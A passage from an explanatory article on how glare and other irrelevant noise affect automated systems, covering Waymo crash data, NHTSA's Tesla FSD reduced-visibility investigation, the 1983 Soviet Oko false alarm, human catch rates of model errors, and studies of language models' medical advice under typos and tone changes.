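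Both comparisons use the average for human drivers, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car could beat that average and still fail to detect a pedestrian whom an alert driver would have seen. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain the whole reduction, because Waymo's cars also had far fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

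The data are too sparse to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, with about a one-in-three chance of none, so Waymo's lack of fatal crashes could easily be luck. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a reliable result.

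The newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and concluded that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, not because of the driving software. This fits the view that missed objects are not a leading cause of serious crashes for these cars, although it doesn't rule out missed objects in the other 44.

### Does the exposure come from driving or from the design?

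No operator has published the ideal test, which would compare cars that differ only in their sensors. Even a rough comparison between companies is impossible at present. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that American operators must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, which rely mainly on cameras, would be an obvious comparison. *Waymo vs. Mensch*, from the German car magazine auto motor und sport, reports 14 crashes for that service, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the mileage. Tesla has also often blacked out the descriptions of the crashes.

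Waymo's low crash rate can't be credited to lidar and radar alone, because its cars also keep to mapped cities, are designed to obey speed limits and never drive drunk. But the rate does show that driving doesn't have to cause a high rate of harm. Some of the exposure is inherent to driving, since any car needs a long distance to stop from high speed and shares the road with people who have not agreed to the risk. But designers decide how fast the car may go, where it may drive and whether blinding one sensor is enough to make it miss a pedestrian.

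Flight 72 supports the same view. The filter that failed was unique to the A330 and its sister model, the A340. Airbus redesigned it so that the same pair of spikes could no longer make the aircraft dive, although aviation was no less demanding afterwards.

A system's exposure to flare therefore depends mainly on its design, and driving determines how much harm a poor design can do. In the example above, a car that relies on one camera at 65 mph has 1.4 seconds to recover from a miss and no other sensor to detect the pedestrian. At 25 mph with a working lidar, it would have about six times as long and a second way to detect the pedestrian. The crash data support the safety of cars more like the second one but provide almost no evidence about the first.

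## What have crashes in sun glare shown?

Waymo's record leaves open the case of a car that relies on cameras alone at highway speed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, comes close to that case. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes in which FSD was running while glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras' view. One of the crashes killed a woman in Arizona.

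### The Arizona crash

On 28 November 2023, sun glare blinded drivers on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix, and some of them crashed. Johna Story, 71, got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around the damaged cars. Moments later, a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged hit her at high speed and killed her. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* calls this the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Krisher (2024), in *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes*, places the crash at Rimrock, about 100 miles north of Phoenix.

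Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The case was settled on undisclosed terms, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*, so no court ruled on whether FSD failed to detect Story or how much the driver was to blame.

### The same sun caused the glare and the danger

When Ma and colleagues added flare to driving images by computer, the flare's position was almost unrelated to who was on the road. In Arizona the two were connected, because sun glare caused a crash that put Story on the road. Severe glare on that stretch was by itself a reason to expect stopped cars and people ahead.

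The glare still fits the definition of irrelevant noise, because a clean image would have shown Story. But flare and people in the road are not independent overall. Engineers assume they are if they separately measure how often each occurs and multiply the two frequencies.

Invented numbers show how large the mistake of assuming that glare and people in the lane are independent can be. Suppose a car meets strong glare on 1 percent of its highway miles, encounters a person standing in its lane once in 100,000 miles, and misses half of such people in glare. If glare and people are independent, the car misses someone because of glare once in 20 million miles. If people are ten times as likely as usual to be in the lane during glare, it happens once in 2 million miles, even though the detector is equally good in both cases. A test that adds flare to ordinary driving images can measure the detector's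 miss rate, but not how much more often people are in the lane during glare.

A car therefore has two reasons to slow down in glare, because its cameras capture less and because other drivers may already have crashed. Software that removed the flare from the image without recording it would also remove the warning that others may have crashed.

The sun ahead of a car also shines into the driver's eyes, so it can impair both the software and the person supervising it at once.

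### What the investigation has found

Tesla reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, under an order requiring carmakers to report crashes involving such systems. In October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of the conditions involved. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or presses for a recall. The details come from the new case's opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

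| | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | PE24031 | EA26002 |
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents under review |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged defect at opening | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD does not detect that its view is impaired and warn the driver appropriately |

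NHTSA first examined whether the car reacts properly when visibility is poor. As the last row shows, it now concentrates on whether the car detects the problem and leaves the driver enough time to respond.

Tesla's cars have software that detects when the cameras' view is impaired and warns the driver, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. Tesla developed this software when it began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. The glare that is noise in pedestrian detection is the signal this system looks for. Setting its threshold means trading needless warnings against the risk that a driver doesn't know the cameras can't see.

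NHTSA wants to know where Tesla set this balance. In a 24-part letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks for the thresholds, the numbers of correct and missed detections, and any trade-offs that came with efforts to reduce needless braking. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system missed the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

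A late alert can be almost as bad as none. At 65 mph, an attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 44 metres before braking and another 60 metres before stopping. To stop in time, the driver needs the alert at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If the alert comes two seconds before, the car hits the obstacle at about 57 mph. Steering around it may take less time, if there is room. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long before each crash the last alert came and how fast the car was going at impact.

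Tesla began work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time, but those crashes might still have happened. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concerns cover the system both before and after the update.

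### How glare differs from fog and dust

NHTSA's summaries don't divide the nine crashes by condition, so calling them all glare crashes would be wrong. Only the Arizona crash has a public account that clearly involves the sun.

Fog and dust are in the air between the camera and the pedestrian, so even a perfect lens would record a washed-out picture. In the terms used earlier, they are part of the true input X. Lens flare, by contrast, arises inside the camera, so a camera with a better lens, or one shaded from the sun, could photograph the same scene without it.

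A lens hood can help against glare but not fog, while driving more slowly helps with both. In glare, a driver can also lower a sun visor and may then see more than the camera does, whereas fog hides the road from everyone.

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility combines the two because both can prevent FSD from classifying what is ahead. The definition covers only conditions that the car cannot clear, and the agency notes that a car may be able to deal with light shining into a camera by adjusting the exposure. That works only if the rest of the scene doesn't become too dark to read.

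### Tesla's position

Krisher reports that Tesla has repeatedly said FSD can't drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. But the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have also made much broader claims. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 of them and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", replying to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

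Tesla's main technical answer to glare is what it calls "direct photon-counting". On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described it as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes, according to the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla presented it to NHTSA that July. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the company asked the agency not to release the marked material because competitors could learn how its cameras and software work.

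The name suggests that the software reads the sensor's raw measurements instead of a finished picture. If so, it could plausibly help with some glare. In the earlier example of heavy haze, a pedestrian's coat and the road behind her both fell outside the picture's brightness range. Raw measurements with a wider range would distinguish them, but the haze would remain, and the contrast would be only 0.07, compared with 0.25 in the clean image. If the light saturated the sensor itself, the raw measurements would be useless too. "Eliminates" is therefore a strong claim, and Tesla has not published evidence for it. In its letter, NHTSA asks for test results and for an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

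On an earnings call in 2026, Tesla executives said the company had changed the cameras and introduced stricter checks on their visibility. According to Electrek, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said recent software makes FSD unavailable if something such as residue build-up obscures a camera's view. Like cleaning the lens, this would help with scattering from dirt but not with ghost images.

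Musk has also defended dropping radar, arguing in private messages that ordinary radar added more noise than useful information, so cameras alone were safer. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes the messages, in which he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. NHTSA has asked for the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title because the contents are not public.

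Tesla began releasing a new version of the software, FSD v15, to customers in November 2026. The company claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases", but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that it has not defined a critical intervention or said what it compared v15 with. The nine crashes all involved earlier versions, so they can't show how v15 performs in glare.

The investigation remains open. Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were due on 12 August 2026, but the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, photon-counting and the radar document. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the case.

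### When the light is on the obstacle

Flare from emergency lights is linked to danger even more closely than flare from the sun. The lights are on the vehicle that the car has to avoid, so the flare appears when there is an obstacle ahead. The emergency vehicle is also there because something has already gone wrong, often an earlier crash.

Flashing lights are part of the clean image, and only the stray light around them is noise. The lights are strong evidence of a stopped vehicle, so in principle they should make detection easier, but only for a detector that has learned what they mean. In the experiments by Feldman and colleagues, the lights lowered general-purpose detectors' confidence that a car was there.

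NHTSA began investigating such crashes in August 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, a simpler system than FSD. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 14 deaths. Those totals cover all kinds of Autopilot crash, so they are weak evidence about emergency lights. The resulting recall covered about 2 million cars and strengthened the checks on driver attention. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Krisher that the investigation had not examined why the cars failed to detect the emergency vehicles and stop for them.

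Similar crashes still happen, although their causes are often unclear. Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where police were dealing with an earlier fatal crash. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on or established that the lights at the scene affected the cameras. As in Arizona, an earlier crash had put people in the path of the next car, but the Fairfield crash can't be counted as evidence that flare caused a system to miss something in the road.

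### Do people do better in glare?

Human drivers crash in sun glare too, as the earlier collision in Arizona shows. Esmaeeli, Mazaheri and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle Safety Countermeasures in Freeways Under Sun Glare* that bright sunlight may impair drivers' vision and lead them to change lane or speed unexpectedly. A fair test of FSD would therefore compare it with people driving in the same glare.

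Tesla's published safety figures aren't enough for that comparison. Over 12 months in North America, Tesla counted one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged and one per 2.0 million miles in Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. It estimates one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Nobody outside the company has audited these numbers, and the FSD figure measures the software together with a supervising driver. Drivers may also choose to use FSD on easier roads.

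Even if the averages are right, they could hide a serious weakness in glare. Suppose 1 percent of FSD's miles are in glare and its collision rate there is ten times its rate elsewhere. Its overall average could still be one collision per 6.0 million miles, but in glare it would have one per 655,000 miles, about the same as Tesla's figure for the average human driver in all conditions.

Whether FSD would then be better or worse than people in glare depends on how much glare affects people:

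| Effect of glare on human collision rate | Human drivers in glare, miles per collision | FSD in glare, miles per collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 660,000 | 655,000 |
| Doubles it | 333,000 | 655,000 |
| Multiplies it by ten | 72,000 | 655,000 |

The same published averages are consistent with FSD having a ninefold advantage or none. The tenfold increase for FSD is an assumption. A larger increase would put FSD behind human drivers in the first row, and a smaller one would put it ahead in all three.

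### What nine crashes cannot prove

Nobody has published how many miles FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust, so the nine crashes don't give a crash rate. The 3.2 million vehicles in the investigation can't replace that mileage figure, because they include every Tesla in the United States that has ever had FSD activated, even if its owner rarely used it. Tesla had only about 1.7 million paying FSD customers across all its markets in late 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for*.

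NHTSA believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. The next table uses invented mileages to show how much the unknowns matter, and its last column assumes that two out of three crashes went uncounted.

| FSD miles in glare, fog or dust | Miles per crash if there were 9 | Miles per crash if there were 27 |
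|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 560,000 | 190,000 |
| 50 million | 5.6 million | 1.9 million |
| 500 million | 56 million | 19 million |

The highest figure in the table is 300 times the lowest. Even if the mileage were known and the count complete, chance would still leave the rate uncertain, because nine crashes are compatible with a true rate from about half to about twice the observed one.

NHTSA was looking for more cases and required Tesla to search its records for them, so the increase from four crashes to nine doesn't show that the problem grew.

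Crash reports also can't show how often the warnings work. If the system detects the glare and the driver takes over in time, there is usually no crash to report. Suppose one warning system fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with glare and another fails in half of them. An investigator who looked only at the resulting crashes would repeatedly find missing or late warnings in both cases. The nine crashes are good evidence that FSD can continue without a timely warning when its cameras can't see well, but estimating how often this happens also requires data on the encounters that ended safely.

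Some of the missing information may never become public. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions limit what outsiders can learn from federal crash records. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode from July 2024 onward. That would show how far FSD drives, but not how much of that distance is in glare, and the data would start after the Arizona crash.

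Tesla could estimate the rest from ordinary driving logs. The time, place and direction of travel would give the sun's position relative to the front camera, and weather records would show whether the sky was clear. NHTSA has requested the exact time and location of each crash, and the same calculation for those crashes would help to distinguish the ones in sun glare from the ones in fog or dust.

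## What changes when the model recommends and a person decides?

A driver using FSD is a human supervisor, who has to notice the car's mistakes and step in. Other systems only make recommendations to a human decider, and nothing happens until that person acts. The argument for this arrangement is that the person can still reject a recommendation if noise misleads the model. How much this lowers the risk depends on how often the person catches errors, which depends on the conditions in which they decide.

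### If the person does nothing

Suppose a drone photographs a road bridge every morning, and software searches the pictures for cracks. One morning, a thin streak of lens flare falls across a concrete beam in a picture, and the software reports it as a crack. If the software can close the bridge by itself, the bridge closes unless the engineer on duty overrides it. If it can only recommend closure, the bridge stays open until she agrees. So if she is busy or unsure and does nothing, the false report closes the bridge only when the software can act by itself.

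The decider's role is often called human-in-the-loop and the supervisor's role human-on-the-loop. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* describes the second as monitoring an autonomous system and intervening only in exceptional cases. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. Both roles can meet that definition, so a promise of human oversight does not specify what happens if the person does nothing.

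Supervision can also be unfair to the supervisor. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning people from active controllers into passive monitors can be a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

A person who declines to act can prevent only the harm from wrong recommendations to act. If the flare instead hides a real crack, the software recommends nothing, so the engineer has nothing to reject and traffic keeps crossing a damaged bridge. She can catch this error only if she looks at the pictures without waiting for a recommendation, like the radiologist in the earlier example, who reads every scan before the model does.

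In some uses, doing nothing is the dangerous choice. If a car only recommended braking and the driver ignored it, the car would hit a pedestrian in its path. A model that only recommends is therefore much better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether to close a bridge because of a hairline crack, than to emergencies on a motorway.

### What the person needs

The engineer needs time to think. She may have hours to decide about a small crack, but some drivers in the FSD crashes had almost no warning. With only a second or two, a person can do little more than accept or reject the recommendation out of habit.

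She also needs information that the noise did not affect. If she has only the flared picture, she may spot evidence that the software missed, but she can't recover anything the flare has erased. Yesterday's photograph or a strain gauge on the beam would help her more. So would her own knowledge that a line extending past the beam into the sky can't be a crack.

Finally, she needs the authority to order a new measurement. An afternoon flight would give her a useful check because the sun would be in a different place, whereas a second picture taken a moment later would contain the same streak.

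### How much a person can lower the error rate

Let p be the model's error rate and c the chance that the person catches an error. Then

harmful error rate = p × (1 − c).

If the model makes one error in 1,000 recommendations and the person catches 90 percent of those errors, the harmful error rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The next table shows what share of errors the person would have to catch to meet various limits on this rate.

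| Highest acceptable rate of harmful errors | Catch rate needed if the model errs once in 100 | Catch rate needed if it errs once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.99999% | 99.9999% |

A person who catches nine errors in ten can make a noisy model good enough for a loose tolerance threshold. Pilots can similarly catch errors made by the aircraft system that warns of No Entry signs. But a person couldn't plausibly be attentive enough to bring a model that errs once in 1,000 down to one harmful error in a billion, because they could miss only one error in a million (c = 0.999999).

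Such a catch rate would also be hard to confirm. By the rule used earlier for failure rates, the person would have to catch about 3 million errors without missing one. If an examiner inserted one artificial error a minute into the person's work, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, the test would take 25 years.

### When glare affects both the model and the person

c should be the person's catch rate for the errors the model actually makes. Suppose glare affects 1 percent of cases, and the model errs in a tenth of those and in no others, so its overall error rate is still 1 in 1,000. The person catches 91 percent of errors in ordinary light but only 30 percent in glare, because the same sun is in their eyes or the same flare is in the picture they have to check.

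An examiner who planted errors in randomly chosen cases would measure a catch rate of about 90 percent and predict one harmful error in 10,000 cases. The true rate is 0.001 × 0.7, or 7 in 10,000. The model makes no errors in ordinary light, so the person's skill at catching them there prevents no harm.

In general, when both rates vary with the conditions,

average of p(1 − c) = (average p) × (1 − average c) − cov(p, c).

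Here the covariance is negative because the person is worst at catching errors where the model makes most of them. This adds 6 in 10,000 to the predicted rate. Glare is then a common cause of both failures, and multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent underestimates the combined rate by a factor of seven.

The covariance can also be positive. Some noise causes software to make errors that are obvious to a person, such as labeling reflected flare as a traffic light. If the person catches 99 percent of such errors, the harmful error rate falls to 1 in 100,000. A human decider is therefore most useful against noise that affects only the machine. The model's advice can also create shared errors by influencing the person who reads it, and the strength of that influence has to be measured by experiment.

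### Correct advice, wrongly rejected

The formula leaves out cases where the model is right and the person overrules it. Out of a million recommendations, the model in the example gets 1,000 wrong, and the person stops 900 of those. If the same person also rejects 1 percent of the 999,000 correct recommendations, that creates 9,990 new errors. With the 100 model errors the person missed, the total is 10,090, compared with 1,000 if the person had accepted every recommendation.

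The person still helps if acting on a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Let H be the harm from a wrong recommendation that the person accepts, K the harm from a correct one that the person rejects, and r the share of correct recommendations rejected. The person reduces the total harm only if

p × c × H > (1 − p) × r × K.

With the numbers above, H has to be more than about 11 times K. For the bridge, K is probably larger than H, because a needless closure disrupts traffic for a day, while rejecting a real warning could kill people. An engineer who rejects 1 percent of correct warnings might do more harm than good. She can largely avoid this by ordering another flight whenever she doubts the software, so that each doubt leads to a few hours' delay instead of leaving a cracked bridge in use.

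### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet early-warning system called Oko falsely reported American missile launches. Its satellites were designed to detect the infrared light of missile exhaust. Conventional software analysed their data and raised the alarm, but it could not launch missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to judge whether the alarm was real.

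The likely cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Oko's designers had the satellites view American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the ground and clouds. That night, however, the satellite on watch, a missile base in Montana and the sun lined up. High clouds, with little air above them to absorb the light, could have acted as mirrors. Forden and colleagues infer this from the geometry and call it a guess. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that a Soviet commission reportedly concluded that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting, which fits this explanation.

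The reflections would have been in the scene, so strictly speaking they were part of the true input, like fog, and not lens flare. A person judging the alarm faced much the same problem as with lens flare, because the light carried no information about missiles.

The system first reported one launch and then four more. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". If the sunlight explanation is right, all five detections had the same cause, so the later four did not independently confirm the first.

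Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely and expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. He knew the system was new and that false alarms happened. His crew found no fault in the equipment, but the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch. Radar operators had seen nothing, although this was weak evidence in the first minutes because ground radar could detect missiles only well after launch. He was even suspicious that the alert was so clear, having passed 28 or 29 levels of checks.

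Much of this information came from outside the satellite data, but he told the BBC that the rules required a decision based on the computer readouts and treated the radar operators as a support service.

A hypothetical example shows how much background knowledge can matter. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and the system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If it never misses an attack, only about one alarm in 100 is real. Suppose also that one attack in 20 would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms show so few. Then only about one in 1,000 alarms showing so few missiles is real. Petrov had no such figures, and he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that he had been far from certain.

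### What is disputed

Accounts differ on what Petrov did. The BBC says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. But the BBC also reports that he called army headquarters about a system malfunction, and the Los Angeles Times reports that he told his commander the information was false. In Podvig's version, which reconciles most of these accounts, the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment that it was false came afterward.

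The larger dispute is over how close the alarm came to causing a war. The BBC presents nuclear retaliation as Soviet protocol. Podvig argues that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, because Soviet plans relied on surviving an attack and then striking back. In his account, the leadership would at most have responded to the alarm by issuing a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. It would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general, told the Los Angeles Times that the leadership would have waited for the radars to confirm an attack. Podvig and Dvorkin differ on what would have counted as confirmation, but agree that a satellite alarm was not enough.

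In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches instead of five. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) counts at least three levels of assessment above Petrov's centre and is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. It also acknowledges that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

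Podvig's case seems stronger because it rests on how the command system worked, though he notes that the surviving record is incomplete. Petrov's judgement helped, but if Podvig is right, much of the safety came from a plan that let Soviet leaders wait for a further measurement, in which sunlight on clouds could not look like an attack. If the attack had been real, waiting would have meant absorbing the first explosions.

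### Why one success is weak evidence

One caught error is very weak evidence of how often people catch errors. Someone who catches only half of all errors still has an even chance of catching any given one. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only catch rates below 5 percent.

Selection bias weakens the evidence further. A false alarm that led to nuclear war would have left few people to study it, so the known cases are bound to be ones in which somebody or something prevented war. Petrov thought the outcome depended on who was on duty. He told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night." If he was right, another officer might have confirmed the same alarm.

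His scepticism also had a possible downside. Podvig writes that Soviet operators widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable and tended to interpret ambiguous signals accordingly. That habit helps catch false alarms, but it would also make people more likely to dismiss a real one. The 1983 alarm was false, so it did not test how operators would respond to a real attack.

Two other false alarms offer some evidence that independent information is useful. In November 1979, a training tape made American command computers display a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980, a faulty chip made them show random numbers of missiles. Forden recounts that officers in both cases checked the raw data from the warning sensors, found no attack and stood down. The faults had not affected the sensor readings, so the officers could check the displays against reliable data. A fault in the sensors would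 have been harder to catch this way.

Podvig describes an incident that comes closer to a measurement of c. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces, and all but one recognised it as a mistake, a catch rate of about 97 percent. Even if the centres judged independently, a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 83 to 99.9 percent. The order was only to raise readiness, so the result may not carry over to an order to launch.

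The same incident shows why adding deciders makes a wrongful action less likely if all of them must agree to it, but more likely if any one of them can act alone. If each of thirty centres rejects a false order 29 times in 30, and they judge independently, all thirty reject it only about 36 percent of the time.

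## Do people catch the wrong recommendations that noise produces?

The examples so far assumed a value for c, the share of a model's errors that a person catches. Experiments with doctors and medical students give some measured values. Other medical experiments measure how often irrelevant noise makes a model's advice wrong.

### Typing errors and medical advice

Hospitals have begun to use language models to help answer patients' messages, which may contain typing errors or stray spaces that have nothing to do with the illness. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) measured how much such details change the models' advice.

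The researchers used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered every text in nine ways. Five were surface changes, such as typing errors or extra spaces. Two changed the tone, making the patient sound unsure or dramatic. The last two swapped or removed signs of the patient's gender, and the researchers left out illnesses for which gender matters, such as ovarian cancer.

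Four models replied to the messages: GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med. A language model then extracted yes-or-no answers to three questions from each reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they should receive something further, such as a test or a scan.

A model can give different advice in response to the same message because it generates its words partly at random. Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted this variation, so the table shows only the additional changes, averaged over the four models.

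| Alteration | Extra changes in advice on managing at home (percentage points) | Extra cases of wrongly switching to home care (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Unsure tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
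| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |

Advice on clinic visits and tests changed less, by about 3 points or fewer for every alteration except the dramatic tone.

Typing errors and extra spaces are the closest to strictly irrelevant noise, because a simple program added them without regard to the illness, just as Ma and colleagues added flare to driving images. Tone is less clear, because a patient who sounds frightened may have good reason to be frightened.

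Outside the experiment, some people make many more typing errors than others, for instance because they know little English or rarely use a computer. They will probably make similar errors in their next message, so asking again may not help, just as more camera frames don't help while flare covers a pedestrian in all of them.

The models wrongly sent more patients home, but their overall accuracy on the three questions did not change, so less harmful errors, such as needless visits, presumably became rarer.

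Under most alterations, advice about visiting a clinic changed more often for women than for men, and the models more often stopped recommending visits that women needed. Extra spaces led to about 7 percent more errors for women than for men. Advice about home care changed more often for men under several alterations, but the models still wrongly told more women than men to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues found similar gaps when they removed the signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender that each model guessed.

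In a second test, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exam questions, in four formats that included a conversation with a simulated patient. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points and extra spaces by 6.7 to 9.1. The other alterations had similar effects, which is odd because some, such as capital letters and a swapped gender, are very different changes. The models may have relied on the questions' familiar wording, or something else common to all the altered versions may have lowered the scores.

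All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these percentages may not apply to current ones. But the earlier results on irrelevant text are a reason not to assume that stronger models are immune. Research on the problem continues. *CLEAR* (2026), for example, deals with noise and ambiguity in medical questions.

### Does the same noise mislead people?

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares how such changes affect 36 medical students and four language models, using 800 original and altered medical texts. For each text, three students answered the same three questions without seeing any model's advice.

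The researchers concluded that changes in tone and gender affected the models more than the students. They measured the mutual information between answers to the original texts and answers to the altered ones, and took a higher value to indicate more stable judgement.

This measure understates the models' stability, because they almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests. Suppose a model recommends home care for 2 patients in 100 and never changes an answer. The mutual information between its two sets of answers is only 0.14 bits. A student who recommends home care for half the patients and changes one answer in ten, evenly in both directions, would score 0.53 bits and so appear more stable. The result may still be right, but the evidence for it is weak.

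People reacted more strongly than the models to text that an AI had rewritten. GPT-4 turned some cases into conversations between a simulated doctor and patient, then summarised what the patient had said. With these summaries, the students recommended home care over 30 percent more often and tests or other resources 20 percent less often than with the original texts, while the models' average recommendations barely changed.

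No student saw two versions of the same case, so some changes in individual answers were disagreements between students. But random disagreement would not push the average in one direction. The summaries may have left out symptoms or made them sound milder. A doctor who checks a model's advice against an AI summary may therefore be less able to catch mistakes than one who reads the patient's own message.

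### Radiologists who received wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next steps in a patient's care. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

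Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent for the inexperienced group, 24.8 percent for the moderately experienced and 45.5 percent for the very experienced. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

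The figures for wrong suggestions are rough values of c. Across all 27 radiologists, the average is about 27 percent. If a model made one error in 1,000, a person with that catch rate would let through about 7 errors in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 at the 90 percent assumed earlier. (This counts a catch only if the radiologist chose the right category. Some may have rejected the suggestion and then chosen another wrong one.)

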